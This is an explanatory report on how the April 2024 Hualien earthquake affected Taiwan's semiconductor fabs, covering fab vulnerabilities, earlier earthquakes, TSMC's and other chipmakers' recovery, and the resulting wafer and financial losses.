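# The April 2024 Hualien earthquake and Taiwan's chip factories

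## How earthquakes damage chip production, and where Taiwan's fabs stood before April 2024

At 7:58 a.m. on 3 April 2024, a strong earthquake struck near Hualien, on Taiwan's east coast. At least 19 people died and more than 1,100 were injured. Damage across the island came to about 81.8 billion New Taiwan dollars (NT$), or US$2.5 billion. Taiwan's chip factories are across the central mountains, more than 100 km from the epicentre. None collapsed, but nearly all stopped work. They included the plants of the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's AI processors.

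### Months of work on every wafer

A chip factory, or fab, builds many chips at once on a wafer, a polished disc of silicon. Machines, which the industry calls tools, coat the wafer with a thin film, print a pattern on it with light, etch away what the pattern leaves exposed and change the electrical properties of what remains. They repeat these steps for each layer. An advanced chip needs many hundreds of steps, and a wafer typically spends about three months in the fab.

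A fab therefore holds many unfinished wafers. If it starts 100,000 wafers a month and each takes three months, about 300,000 are in process at any moment, ranging from nearly bare to nearly finished. Losing a nearly finished wafer wastes months of tool time, and its replacement has to start from the beginning.

Some of these fabs belong to foundries, companies such as TSMC and its smaller rival UMC that make chips to other firms' designs. Others make DRAM, the main working memory of computers. A finished AI unit combines a foundry-made processor with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked DRAM chips wired vertically so that data can move in and out very fast. TSMC joins the two with a packaging method called CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), which sets the processor and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of dense wiring, then mounts the assembly on a base. A shortage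 of processors, memory or packaging capacity is enough to delay the finished unit.

### What shaking does inside a fab

Some of the harm comes from a fab's own safeguards. *Taiwan 403 Earthquake* (Lee, 2024), a review for the insurance broker Lockton, reports that accelerometers cut off hazardous gases and chemicals when the ground moves too much, and that tools can shut themselves down in shaking that would hardly damage a house. A shutdown does little harm to an empty tool, but a wafer halfway through a step may come out with a film too thin or a trench too shallow. Engineers can strip off a badly printed light-sensitive coating and print it again, but they can't put back silicon that a tool has etched away, so many of these wafers become scrap.

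The most fragile tool is the vertical diffusion furnace, which bakes wafers in an upright quartz tube. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, the wafers lie flat, one above another, in a rack that enters the tube from below. Quartz withstands the heat but is brittle, and some of these furnaces are more than 3 metres tall. Lee attributes the breakages in April 2024 to stress at the bottom of the tubes, where they rest on baseplates, and impact at the top. At some sites more than 60% of the furnaces had broken quartz, and thousands of wafers flew out of their racks and shattered.

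Heavier tools can slide. Lee estimates that a floor has to accelerate at about 0.20 g, a fifth of the acceleration of gravity, to overcome the friction under a typical tool. In April 2024 the ground at the science parks accelerated at 0.07 to 0.1 g and most cleanroom floors at under 0.15 g, so even poorly fixed tools mostly stayed in place.

One fab was an exception. Its staff had screwed down the steel plates that cover the gaps between sections of raised floor, because the plates warped and got in the way of wafer carts. The gaps let the sections move independently. With the plates locked, the floor could not slide, and its acceleration rose to nearly 0.4 g, while nearby cleanrooms in the same building stayed below about 0.14 g. Wafers broke, as did parts of the furnaces and the ion implanters, which shoot charged atoms into the silicon.

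Earthquakes can also damage wafers waiting between steps, which sit in sealed boxes in automated storage towers called stockers. In a strong shock, the boxes slide into the frame or fall out, and clearing the wreckage is hard and delays the restart. Pipes are also vulnerable, especially in older fabs, where Lee found lines on individual hangers with little or no bracing and some pipes hanging from other pipes. A burst water line can flood the floor below. Cleanroom ceilings hang from the building and sway out of sync with it. They can bend the overhead rails that carry wafers or, at worst, fall and contaminate the room, according to engineers at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University (NYCU, 2024).

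Loss of electricity stops even an undamaged fab. Emergency generators usually run the exhaust fans, lighting and fire protection, and leave nothing for production.

Recalibrating and testing a tool often takes longer than replacing its broken parts. A lithography scanner, which prints circuit patterns, must align each new pattern with the last to within a few nanometres, and a jolt too weak to break anything can shift its optics by more than that. Engineers have to measure, adjust, print test wafers and measure again before they use the scanner for production. A furnace with a new tube also needs cleaning, heating and trial runs. Because each wafer returns to the same kinds of tool many times, the slowest group of tools to recover limits the whole fab's output. The tool recovery rate, the share of tools back in working order, therefore tends to be higher than the share of normal output restored.

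### Magnitude and intensity

An earthquake has one magnitude, which measures its size at the source, but its intensity, the strength of shaking, varies from place to place. Taiwan's Central Weather Administration grades intensity from 0 to 7, splitting levels 5 and 6 into a weaker and a stronger half (5- and 5+, 6- and 6+). A magnitude 6.8 earthquake on 31 March 2002 had an intensity of 4 in Hsinchu and 2 in Tainan. UMC (2002) reported a day or two of reduced output and a small number of scrapped wafers, but no effect at its Tainan fab.

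An earthquake's effect on a fab depends on the local intensity, which reports often confuse with magnitude. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news outlet, has written that fabs must shut down in an earthquake of "magnitude 4" or more, which makes sense only as an intensity. On 3 April 2024 the intensity reached 6+ in Hualien (Taipei Times, 2024). Most foundries experienced an intensity of about 4, according to the market researcher TrendForce, cited in Evertiq's *Earthquake update* (2024).

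Taiwan's agency put the April earthquake's magnitude at 7.2, while the US Geological Survey (USGS) put it at 7.4. Stein, Toda and colleagues (2024) note the difference at the start of *Magnitude 7.4 shock ruptures a fault in the Longitudinal Valley*. The two figures are different measures. The 7.2 is a local magnitude, which seismologists calculate from the height of the waves recorded on nearby instruments, corrected for distance. It relies on fairly rapid vibrations. Among very large earthquakes, these vibrations don't get stronger as the ruptures get bigger, so the local scale tends to underestimate magnitude.

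Moment magnitude avoids that problem. It starts from the seismic moment M₀: the stiffness of the rock, times the area of fault that slipped, times the average slip. The formula, with M₀ in newton-metres, is

Mw = ⅔ × (log₁₀ M₀ − 9.1)

USGS's *M 7.4* (2024) lists a moment of 1.411 × 10²⁰ newton-metres, which gives 7.37. (Lee attaches the symbol for moment magnitude to the 7.2, a common slip.)

The agencies also disagree about the location. USGS puts the epicentre 15 km south of Hualien City and the depth at 40 km. Taiwan's agency put the epicentre 25 km south-southeast of the county hall and the depth at 15.5 km, according to OCAC News.

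### Where the fabs lie

Taiwan's fabs are spread along the north and west of the island. TrendForce listed their maximum monthly capacity for the second quarter of 2024 in a table that Evertiq's *Taiwan earthquake spares DRAM and foundry production* (2024) republished. The version below adds what each company makes and the approximate straight-line distance from the epicentre. The newer chips are made on 12-inch wafers, which have more than twice the area of 8-inch ones.

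| Area and distance | Company | Products | 12-inch wafers a month | 8-inch wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linkou and Taoyuan, 145 km | Nanya | DRAM | 71,000 | – |
| | Vanguard | Foundry, older nodes | – | 66,000 |
| Hsinchu and Miaoli, 130 km | TSMC | Foundry | 170,000 | 290,000 |
| | PSMC | Foundry and memory | 130,000 | 120,000 |
| | UMC | Foundry, older nodes | – | 250,000 |
| | Vanguard | Foundry, older nodes | – | 184,000 |
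| Taichung, 115 km | TSMC | Foundry | 350,000 | – |
| | Micron (including Taoyuan) | DRAM | 190,000 | – |
| | Winbond | Memory | 10,000 | – |
| Tainan, 160 km | TSMC | Foundry, including advanced nodes | 625,000 | 147,000 |
| | UMC | Foundry | 125,000 | – |
| Kaohsiung, 175 km | Winbond | Memory | 14,000 | – |

(A node is a generation of manufacturing technology, named in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations.)

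TSMC has about two-thirds of the 12-inch capacity in this table, and more than half of that is in Tainan. Tainan also held 58% of Taiwan's capacity for advanced logic (processors rather than memory), according to TechInsights' *Taiwan Earthquake Expected to Have a Short-Term Impact*. Nvidia's AI chips of the time came from TSMC's 4 nm lines there. So the most valuable production for AI was farther from this epicentre than any other large cluster. Of the fab sites, those around Linkou in the north had the strongest shaking, at intensity 4 to 5. They mainly made DRAM and older kinds of chip. Micron had DRAM fabs in Taiwan, but the other two big DRAM makers, Samsung and SK hynix, did not.

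These figures are maximums, and actual output was lower. TrendForce put the utilisation of fabs on older nodes at 50 to 80%, so they had spare capacity to make up lost wafers.

### The 1999 Jiji earthquake

Hsinchu's fabs had been through a worse earthquake on 21 September 1999. The Jiji earthquake, with a moment magnitude of 7.7, killed more than 2,300 people. Its epicentre was about 120 km from the Hsinchu Science Park, which then had 28 fabs, six of them TSMC's.

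The 1999 earthquake did surprisingly little damage to the big foundries. UMC's *Initial Inspection Shows No Apparent Damage To Fabs After Earthquake* (1999) listed broken quartz, including furnace tubes, and a few fallen ceiling tiles. Semiconductor Digest reported that observers from the industry association SEMI found few foundries had bolted their tools to the floor, so machines could slide or topple.

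The 1999 earthquake tilted transmission towers, and the blackout and rationing that followed lasted almost two weeks in parts of the island. Standby power let TSMC shut down its tools in an orderly way, but production needed the full supply (TSMC, 1999). TSMC was getting a quarter of its usual electricity on day three, and full power returned on day five. UMC expected inspection and maintenance to take another three to five days after its power returned, and it was back at its previous production level about ten days after the earthquake.

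Semiconductor Digest reports that TSMC's wafer production was at 90% of normal by day eight after the 1999 earthquake, but that figure may describe equipment rather than output. In its statement of 28 September, TSMC (1999) said it had released 90% of its equipment for production and expected "wafer moves", a measure of work done, to reach 80% by the end of the month.

TSMC estimated that it would scrap 28,000 wafers and lose NT$2.8 billion in sales, though insurance would keep the effect on profit below NT$1 billion. UMC expected to scrap less than 10% of its wafers in process. Taiwan's semiconductor manufacturers together lost about NT$16.7 billion, or US$539 million at the time.

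UMC's accounts are the best evidence of whether the shaking or the power failure did more harm. The company blamed the loss of power for a drop of about NT$1.37 billion in the group's September revenue, more than four times the NT$300 million it set aside to replace quartz tubes and other damaged materials. These figures don't fully separate the two causes, since furnace repairs went on during the blackout and would have reduced production anyway. But Lee also concludes that the power failure did more harm across the industry, and this fits what happened at TSMC, where tools that had survived the shaking had no power for days.

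### Protection since 1999, and the test of 2016

Taiwan's building code is meant to keep a fab from collapsing on the people inside, not to keep it running, so any protection beyond that is the owner's decision. TSMC's *Earthquake Continuity Plans Surpassing Legal Requirements* gives the company's own chronology. From 2000, TSMC designed the main structure of new buildings for forces 25% above the legal minimum, and non-structural parts for 50% above, and it fitted new anchors to its equipment. From 2008, it built new fabs with dampers, which absorb the energy of the building's movement and cut its response by 15 to 20%. It added special piles under new Tainan fabs in 2012, a seismic isolation platform for furnaces in 2013 and an early-warning system in 2015.

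On 6 February 2016 an earthquake of moment magnitude 6.4 struck southern Taiwan. It released only about a thirtieth of the energy of the 2024 earthquake, but it was close to Tainan, where TSMC's fabs had never been shaken harder. The anchors held, and TSMC (2016) announced the same day that no equipment had shifted, that more than 95% of tools could be back to normal in two to three days, and that the quarter's shipments would fall by no more than 1%.

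Eleven days later TSMC (2016) conceded that more wafers were damaged than it had first thought and that some tools would take longer to recover. About 100,000 12-inch wafers from one part of the site would be delayed by 10 to 50 days, into the next quarter, and 20,000 8-inch wafers from an older fab would also slip into that quarter. The buildings were sound and the power supply was not seriously damaged, so this time the shaking itself had done the harm. The earthquake cut the quarter's gross margin by 2.2 percentage points, according to TSMC (2016), or roughly NT$4.5 billion. NYCU puts the losses of the high-tech industry in the south at more than NT$100 billion, which looks high by comparison.

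Yen-Po Wang, a professor of civil engineering at NYCU, estimates that objects falling from automated storage units, called stockers, caused 60 to 70% of the losses. TSMC responded by adding stoppers to its stockers and braces to its ceilings, and other fabs fitted dampers to their stockers. Hundreds of tall, narrow carts also tipped over in 2016 because staff had always locked the wheels to keep them from rolling. Full-scale tests showed that the carts stay upright with the brakes off.

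Furnaces needed more elaborate protection. On the isolation platform that NYCU tested, the furnace rests on sliders in shallow curved dishes. When the floor jerks sideways, the sliders move in the dishes, so less of the jolt reaches the quartz, and gravity then brings the furnace back to the centre. In a full-scale test the platform moved 10 cm, within the 18 cm available. Lee and the NYCU engineers both report that such devices worked well in April 2024, but they developed or promoted the devices themselves, and neither compares protected and unprotected furnaces in the same fab.

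TSMC has also prepared its staff for earthquakes. After 2016 it worked on salvaging tools and restarting production faster, according to *Risk Management*, part of its annual report for that year. TSMC says each fab now holds continuity drills for events such as earthquakes at least every two years. It has also introduced quarterly emergency drills for compound disasters, such as a power cut after an earthquake.

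## 3 to 8 April 2024: evacuations, inspections and restarts

The first shock came at 7:58 a.m. on Wednesday, 3 April, and a second, of magnitude 6.5, followed at 8:11. Taiwan's disaster research centre, NCDR, counted 15 more above magnitude 4 by 10 a.m. (*0403 Hualien Earthquake 1st Impacts Assessment Report*, 2024). Chipmakers had to decide whether to evacuate their buildings and when to send people back in while the aftershocks continued.

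### Evacuations on the first morning

TSMC evacuated some fabs and stopped some of its tools. It kept staff inside its most advanced fabs in Tainan, however, and stopped only some of the tools there for inspection. It also suspended construction at all its sites in Taiwan until it had checked them. UMC stopped tools and evacuated parts of its sites in Hsinchu and Tainan, as Wu (2024) reported in *Leading chipmaker TSMC evacuates staff and pauses some machinery*.

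The law seems to explain part of this pattern. Wang (2024), in *Chip companies report limited damage*, quotes a deputy head of the Hsinchu Science Park's administration, who said companies had to evacuate because the earthquake was "larger than magnitude 5". She almost certainly meant intensity, because a rule based on magnitude would have applied to the whole island, including the Tainan fabs that TSMC did not evacuate. UMC evacuated its Tainan buildings even though the intensity there was the same as at TSMC's, so companies evidently also had stricter rules of their own.

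Reports from the first morning don't always agree on which companies had stopped production. The same official told Wang that TSMC, UMC and PSMC had halted some production lines in the park. But TrendForce's *Taiwan Hit by 7.2 Magnitude Earthquake* (2024), also relying on the park administration, lists PSMC and UMC in Hsinchu as operating normally. The two accounts may describe different hours, or plants with a few idle lines may have been counted as operating normally.

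The electricity supply held up far better than in 1999. More than 300,000 households lost power, but 70% of them had it back by 9:30 a.m. (Rogelberg, 2024, *TSMC shrugs off Taiwan's biggest earthquake in 25 years*). TSMC's fabs did not lose power, so the company could begin testing its tools within hours.

### How hard the science parks shook

TSMC's fullest account of the earthquake, a filing of 18 April (TSMC, 2024), gave a maximum intensity of 5 for the science parks at Hsinchu, Longtan and Zhunan, and 4 for those at Taichung and Tainan. (The filing uses "magnitude" to mean intensity, a common confusion.) TrendForce's *Post-Earthquake Survey Update* (2024), published on 4 April, instead placed all of TSMC's Hsinchu fabs in a zone of intensity 4.

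Both could be right. TSMC gave the maximum for each park, and other parts of a park may have shaken less. The Hsinchu park also spans Hsinchu County, where official readings reached 5, and Hsinchu City, where they reached only 4. Level 5 on Taiwan's scale starts at a ground acceleration of about 0.08 g, which is within the range of 0.07 to 0.1 g that Lee reported for the science parks. The evacuations fit TSMC's figure somewhat better, if the legal duty does begin at 5.

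### TSMC's recovery, from Wednesday to Saturday

TSMC published its first recovery figures on the evening of 3 April. Within 10 hours of the earthquake, by about 6 p.m., it had restored more than 70% of its tools overall and more than 80% at newer fabs such as Fab 18, the Tainan complex that makes 3 nm and 5 nm chips, including the 4 nm variant that Nvidia used. The earthquake had damaged a small number of tools, but none of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tools, which print the finest patterns and are among the most expensive machines in a fab. TSMC told Rogelberg that the affected facilities should resume production during the night.

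DIGITIMES published a much more alarming account alongside these figures. In *Latest Update*, an unnamed source told Chen that beams and columns had broken at TSMC's 3 nm fab in Tainan, that all the EUV machines there had stopped and that pipes had burst at a fab in Hsinchu. Chen could not reach TSMC to check. The claim about the pipes was probably right, given what TrendForce found the next day. The EUV machines could have stopped without being damaged. The claim about broken beams and columns is less plausible, because TSMC later reported no structural damage at any fab and could hardly have restored 80% of the tools by the same evening in a building with broken columns.

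The burst pipes were at Fab 12, TSMC's research and development headquarters in Hsinchu. According to TrendForce, water damaged equipment there, mainly for the 2 nm process. That process was not yet in mass production, so the damage threatened its development more than current shipments. TrendForce thought TSMC might have to buy replacement tools and slightly raise its capital spending. Two weeks later TSMC left its capital budget for the year at US$28 billion to US$32 billion, a range wide enough to cover a few new tools.

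TSMC's packaging plants at Longtan and Zhunan mattered more to the supply of AI chips. Customers had booked all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, and Nvidia accounted for more than half of the orders, according to industry sources cited in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC maintains sales guidance despite disrupted production caused by quake* (2024). TSMC evacuated both plants. Inspectors found water damage to the chillers, which supply cold water for cooling, but backup units took over. TrendForce reported that both plants resumed work immediately after the evacuation.

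TrendForce's news service, which works separately from its researchers, was less sure about Longtan. TSMC had said on 4 April that some production lines in harder-shaken areas needed more time for adjustment and calibration before returning to fully automated production. *After Taiwan's Strong Earthquake, Latest Recovery Progress of Major Foundries* (2024), which draws on the Taiwanese outlet TechNews, suggests that TSMC meant the Longtan packaging plant. The article mentions shifted machines, damaged pipes, disrupted network signals and equipment settings that staff had to re-enter. This is a detailed guess about a site TSMC did not name, and a plant can restart some lines at once while others wait for days. Even so, the article makes "immediately" look too strong for Longtan.

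Engineers worked day and night through a public holiday. By 4 April TSMC had restored more than 80% of the tools across all its fabs, and it expected to finish at Fab 18 and other new fabs that evening. On the evening of 5 April the company announced that its equipment had largely recovered, again except for certain production lines in the areas that shook harder. It also kept its sales forecast for the year.

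In its filing of 18 April, TSMC no longer mentioned any exception and said that it had fully recovered "by the end of the third day". If 3 April was the first day, the third ended only hours after the company had said that some lines were still not ready. More plausibly, TSMC was counting 72 hours from the earthquake, which ended on the morning of Saturday 6 April. Either way, the slowest lines took about three days to recover, and most of the equipment took one or two.

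### What TrendForce could know on 3 and 4 April

TrendForce began contacting manufacturers within hours of the earthquake. Its first survey, *Minimal Initial Damage to DRAM and Foundry Production Lines Following Major Earthquake* (2024), came out on 3 April and covered DRAM makers in the north and centre of the island and foundries along the whole west coast. No manufacturer had reported serious equipment damage. TrendForce was still assessing losses, including broken wafers and furnace tubes.

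TrendForce said that TSMC had not evacuated the Tainan fabs that supplied Nvidia with AI chips but had shut down some tools for inspection. It predicted a quick restart with minimal effect on supply. Nvidia said the same day, after consulting its manufacturing partners, that it expected no disruption. Analysts at the bank Barclays were more worried, noting that some high-end chips need weeks of uninterrupted processing in a vacuum, so even a short stop could spoil them.

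At that stage TrendForce had good grounds for ruling out a catastrophe, since a collapsed building or a long blackout would have been obvious. It had much less evidence of how many wafers were ruined. A crack in a furnace tube can stay hidden until the furnace has cooled, and a wafer may look fine but fail a measurement later. *Taiwan Earthquake Causes Partial Wafer Plant Equipment Shutdown, Limited Impact Expected* (2024), from TrendForce's news service, reported an industry view that checking wafers, tubes and pipes would take at least one to two days. TrendForce published its forecast before that time had passed.

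By its second survey, on 4 April, TrendForce had details for individual fabs and was more confident. The survey's title called foundry and DRAM production "unaffected", although the text described water damage at Fab 12, disrupted operations at the memory maker Nanya and a continuing assessment at Micron. TrendForce argued that fabs on older nodes would quickly make up their losses with spare capacity. That argument doesn't apply to the fabs making AI chips, which had less spare capacity. For them, the optimistic forecast depended on the stoppage being short.

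TrendForce also credited the fabs' construction with reducing the shaking by one to two intensity levels, which is hard to reconcile with the measurements. Around level 4, one level is roughly a threefold difference in acceleration, but TSMC claims a much smaller reduction for its dampers. Lee's figures for cleanroom floors don't suggest that the floors generally moved less than the ground outside. Moderate shaking, anchored equipment and a steady power supply probably contributed more to the good outcome.

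### Why recovered tools are not output

TrendForce reported that TSMC's advanced fabs had resumed more than 90% of operations within 6 to 8 hours. TSMC reported that Fab 18 had recovered more than 80% of its tools after 10 hours. Both figures could be correct, since "more than 80%" can include 90%, and TrendForce counted "operations" across all the 5, 4 and 3 nm plants without defining the term. But one would expect operations to recover more slowly than tools, and these figures seem to show the opposite.

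The time needed to test tools is another reason for doubt. In *Equipment in Taiwan fabs have been fully recovered after April 3 earthquake*, Singal (2024) reports consultant Danish Faruqui's estimate that trial runs after a strong earthquake take 6 to 10 hours for some tools and 15 to 20 hours for EUV scanners. These numbers come from his firm's computer model of the fabs, so they are rough, and a scanner that never stopped might need less time. But if they are close to right, a fab that depends on EUV could not have been at 90% of normal production by mid-afternoon. TSMC's figure is safer to use, as long as readers treat it as a count of tools.

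A fab can have a high tool recovery rate and still be far from normal production. Suppose a fab has 1,000 tools, including 50 scanners, and after an earthquake everything works except 25 of the scanners. Its tool recovery rate is 97.5%. But every wafer has to pass through a scanner for each patterned layer, so if the scanners were fully busy before the earthquake, the fab can now process only half as many wafers as usual.

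A fab may produce less than normal even after all its tools are running again. Engineers may be moving wafers by hand where automation isn't ready, and test wafers take up time that product wafers would otherwise use. Ruined wafers also reduce later shipments. If the earthquake destroyed a batch two months into a three-month process, the fab will ship fewer finished wafers a month later, when that batch was due, even if the tools are running well by then.

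News reports often missed this difference. Taiwan News reported TSMC's figure of 70% of tools recovered as 70% of "production lines" back in operation. TSMC's executives were not always careful either. On the *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024), the finance chief, Wendell Huang, said that tools had fully recovered by the end of the third day, while the chief executive, C. C. Wei, spoke of "full operation" at all fabs within three days. But TSMC still had lost production to make up, and Wei thanked customers for their patience while it worked to do so during the rest of the quarter.

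### UMC and the other chipmakers

In its first announcement, on 3 April, UMC (2024) said that the earthquake had "no material impact" on its operations. Automatic safety measures had gone off at its Hsinchu fabs and at Fab 12A in Tainan, and some wafers on the line were affected, but operations and shipments were "resuming as normal".

A UMC spokesperson later said that the 12-inch wafer fab in Tainan was only slightly affected, according to a TechNews report relayed by TrendForce. The 8-inch fabs in Hsinchu were affected more. Some machines there had shifted out of position, and some quartz tubes, sprinkler heads and office ceilings had broken, but the spokesperson said the machinery was undamaged. Unnamed market sources expected UMC to need two or three days, possibly a week, to reposition the machines, clear up the damaged wafers and replace the tubes.

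"Material" is a financial term, and a company of UMC's size can replace a lot of quartz without a material loss. Most of its lines also had spare capacity. So the announcement may well have been accurate, but customers could learn little from it about when a particular Hsinchu fab would be back to normal. TrendForce's 4 April account of UMC's plants resuming after "brief shutdowns" is vague in the same way, because a fab can reopen on the first day and still be replacing furnace tubes a week later.

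Vanguard reported that about 80% of its affected tools were back to normal by noon on 4 April. PSMC and the memory maker Winbond reported no damage.

The two big DRAM makers took longer to give details. TrendForce said that the earthquake had disrupted operations at Nanya's Fab 3A in New Taipei. On the evening of 3 April, Taiwan time, Micron (2024) said only that its staff were safe and that it was evaluating the effect on operations and supply. TrendForce expected Micron's plants to recover fully within a few days, but its next survey of DRAM makers, summarised in Evertiq's *Taiwan DRAM manufacturers gradually resume production* (2024), found that Micron's Taoyuan site had regained only about 80% of its wafer capacity. According to TrendForce's *Micron Expects 4-6% Quarterly DRAM Supply Impact Post Taiwan Earthquake* (2024), Micron said on 11 April that the earthquake had done no permanent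 damage but that DRAM production had still not fully recovered.

| Site | Evacuation on 3 April | Tools stopped | Progress of the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Hsinchu | Some fabs | Some | Most tools back by 5 April |
| TSMC, Longtan and Zhunan (packaging) | Yes | Yes | Work resumed after the evacuation; some Longtan lines possibly days later |
| TSMC, Tainan (advanced fabs) | No | Some | Over 80% of tools at Fab 18 after 10 hours; full recovery expected on the evening of 4 April |
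| UMC, Hsinchu | Partial | Yes | Repairs expected to take from two days to a week |
| UMC, Tainan | Partial | Yes | Normal by noon on 4 April |
| Vanguard | Yes | Yes | About 80% of affected tools by noon on 4 April |
| PSMC | Yes | Some | Work resumed by 4 April |
| Nanya, New Taipei | Unclear | Yes | Still disrupted on 4 April |
| Micron | Unclear | Yes | Incomplete on 11 April |

The Tainan entry for UMC comes from the park's administration, which said that TSMC's factories there were also operating normally by noon on 4 April. TSMC did not expect to finish at Fab 18 until that evening, so the administration probably described factories as operating normally even if some tools were still being calibrated.

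### The aftershocks of 23 April

Strong aftershocks shook the fabs again less than three weeks later. The Japan Meteorological Agency (2024) lists two on 23 April, one of magnitude 6.7 at 2:26 a.m. Taiwan time and one of magnitude 6.5 at 2:32 a.m.

TSMC said in Cleanroom Technology's *TSMC comments on cleanroom evacuation* (2024) that none of the aftershocks reached its threshold for sending people outdoors. Cleanroom staff at a few fabs moved to other parts of the building as a precaution. The company said its facility and safety systems were working normally and it expected no effect on operations. Individual tools may have paused for checks, but the aftershocks don't appear to have shut down any of TSMC's fabs a second time.

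## April to July 2024: scrapped wafers, financial losses and memory supply

Press reports put TSMC's loss at about US$60 million on the day of the earthquake. M+ Global's *TSMC Hit by Magnitude 7.2 Earthquake* (2024) attributes the figure to the research department of "Guotai", a stockbroker that may be part of Taiwan's Cathay group, which has the same name in Chinese. The broker expected TSMC to lose less than six hours of work and less than 0.5% of profit margin.

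Report.az's *Taiwan’s TSMC estimates its loss from quake at nearly $60M* (2024) gave the same US$60 million as TSMC's own estimate. It cited the Russian newspaper Kommersant, which had cited Taiwan's Commercial Times. The attribution to TSMC is probably a mistake introduced in the re-reporting. TSMC was still inspecting its fabs that day, and it described even its estimate two weeks later as preliminary.

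The broker may have based its figure on lost production time alone. TSMC's revenue was about US$20 billion a quarter, or some US$220 million a day, so six hours of work was worth about US$55 million. Calculated this way, the figure would leave out scrapped wafers and broken equipment.

### TSMC's loss of NT$3 billion

On its earnings call of 18 April, TSMC said the earthquake would lower its second-quarter gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its goods, by about half a percentage point, mainly because of scrapped wafers and lost materials. In a separate announcement that evening, it estimated the loss at about NT$3 billion after insurance (TSMC, 2024; Chen and Lin, 2024, *TSMC to recognize earthquake damage losses of NT$3 billion in 2Q24*). Reuters' *TSMC estimates losses of $92.4 million due to Taiwan earthquake* (2024) gave the figure in US dollars as $92.4 million.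 TSMC did not disclose how much the insurers would pay, so the total damage is unknown.

The two figures cover slightly different things, although they look consistent because 50 basis points of US$20 billion is US$100 million. In a note on disaster losses in its second-quarter accounts, TSMC divided the NT$3 billion between the cost of revenue, which lowers gross margin, and other operating expenses, which don't. The accounts also show an NT$1.15 billion write-down of facilities and machinery that the earthquake had made unusable. This was almost certainly recorded under other operating expenses, which rose by nearly the same amount, from NT$0.13 billion to NT$1.27 billion, according to TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2024).

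That leaves about NT$1.85 billion in the cost of revenue, or 27 basis points of the quarter's actual revenue. The effect on gross margin may therefore have been closer to 30 basis points than 50, depending on where TSMC booked the insurance money.

The write-down is consistent with TSMC's statement that its critical tools escaped damage. Machinery accounted for NT$1.10 billion of the write-down, or about US$34 million. A single EUV scanner costs well over US$100 million, so TSMC can't have written off a new one.

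TSMC still put the loss at about NT$3 billion in its annual report, compared with NT$5.3 billion for the January 2025 earthquakes. The 2024 loss was about 0.45% of second-quarter revenue, or about ten hours of sales.

### How many wafers TSMC scrapped

TSMC said that "a certain number of wafers in process" had to be scrapped, but it never gave a count. Its accounts allow a crude estimate. TSMC valued its work in process at NT$175 billion at the end of June, so if the NT$1.85 billion loss was nearly all scrap, it lost about 1% of that value. A wafer spends around three months in the fab, so the number in process should be close to a quarter's shipments, which were 3.1 million when converted to 12-inch wafers. One percent of that is about 30,000 wafers.

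The actual number of scrapped wafers could easily be half or double that estimate. Insurance payments offset some of the loss from scrap, which would make the number higher. It would be lower if part of the loss came from broken quartz and spoiled chemicals, or if a high proportion of the wafers were expensive advanced ones.

Even so, the estimate is useful for testing a much bolder claim by G. Dan Hutcheson, an analyst at TechInsights, who wrote in *The Chip Insider* on 12 April that TSMC's readiness for earthquakes had "improved by 56,000X since 1995". He seems to have been comparing loss rates, but non-subscribers can read only a summary, with the number of wafers in the tools, the number lost and the loss rate blanked out. The summary doesn't identify the 1995 baseline either.

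The claim that the loss rate has fallen 56,000-fold since 1995 can't be right for all wafers in process. Even if an earthquake in 1995 had ruined every wafer, a drop that large would mean TSMC lost at most one wafer in 56,000 in April 2024, or about 55 of the 3.1 million in process. That is too few to account for a loss in the billions of NT dollars. The claim might be right for a smaller group, such as wafers inside certain tools' chambers at the moment of the shock, but that is impossible to check without the missing numbers.

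Hutcheson also wrote that the fabs were "operation in one day", which is fair for most of the equipment, but the slowest lines took about three days. He saw "no measurable impact" at that point, but TSMC measured one six days later.

There is some evidence that TSMC's factories have become better protected against earthquakes. The 2016 earthquake reduced the company's quarterly gross margin by 2.2 percentage points, at least four times as much as the 2024 earthquake did. But the 2016 earthquake also shook Tainan harder, so better protection can't account for the whole difference. The 1999 earthquake is even harder to compare, because the long blackout caused much of that year's loss.

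### The second-quarter result and the price of electricity

TSMC reported its second-quarter results on 18 July. They were better than it had forecast after the earthquake.

| | Forecast, 18 April | Result, 18 July |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | US$19.6–20.4 billion | US$20.82 billion |
| Gross margin | 51–53% | 53.2% |
| Operating margin | 40–42% | 42.5% |

TSMC's cautious margin forecast owed more to electricity prices than to the earthquake. The company's electricity price in Taiwan had risen 25% on 1 April, two days before the earthquake, after a 17% rise a year earlier. TSMC expected the increase to reduce gross margin by 70 to 80 basis points in the quarter and by 60 to 70 in the second half of the year. It expected a one-time reduction of 50 basis points from the earthquake.

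Together the two would have lowered the margin by 1.2 to 1.3 percentage points. TSMC forecast a drop of 1.1 points, from 53.1% to 52% at the midpoint of its range, so it must have expected small gains elsewhere. The margin actually rose slightly, to 53.2%. TSMC credited lower costs and a more favourable exchange rate, which outweighed the drag from its new 3 nm production. Without the earthquake loss, the margin would have been up to half a point higher.

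The earthquake's effect on revenue is harder to determine. TSMC's revenue for the quarter was US$420 million above the top of its forecast range, which is consistent with its expectation that it would make up most of the lost production within the quarter. But demand for 3 nm and 5 nm chips was strong, and TSMC might have sold even more if it had not scrapped any wafers.

### Heavier losses at smaller companies

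The DRAM maker Nanya lost far more for its size. Quartr's *Nanya Technology (2408) Q2 2024 earnings summary* (2026) lists NT$657 million in earthquake losses on revenue of NT$9.92 billion, or 6.6%. That is about 15 times TSMC's proportion, although Quartr doesn't specify whether Nanya's figure is net of insurance. Nanya's net loss for the quarter was NT$813 million, so the earthquake made up about four-fifths of it. (The company's operating loss was larger, at NT$2.3 billion, but other income offset much of that.)

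Location is part of the explanation, since Nanya's fab was in the north, among the fabs that shook hardest. TSMC could also spread its losses over many sites, whereas Shilov (2024), in *Impact of Taiwanese Earthquake on DRAM Output to be Negligible in Q2*, counts a single Nanya fab.

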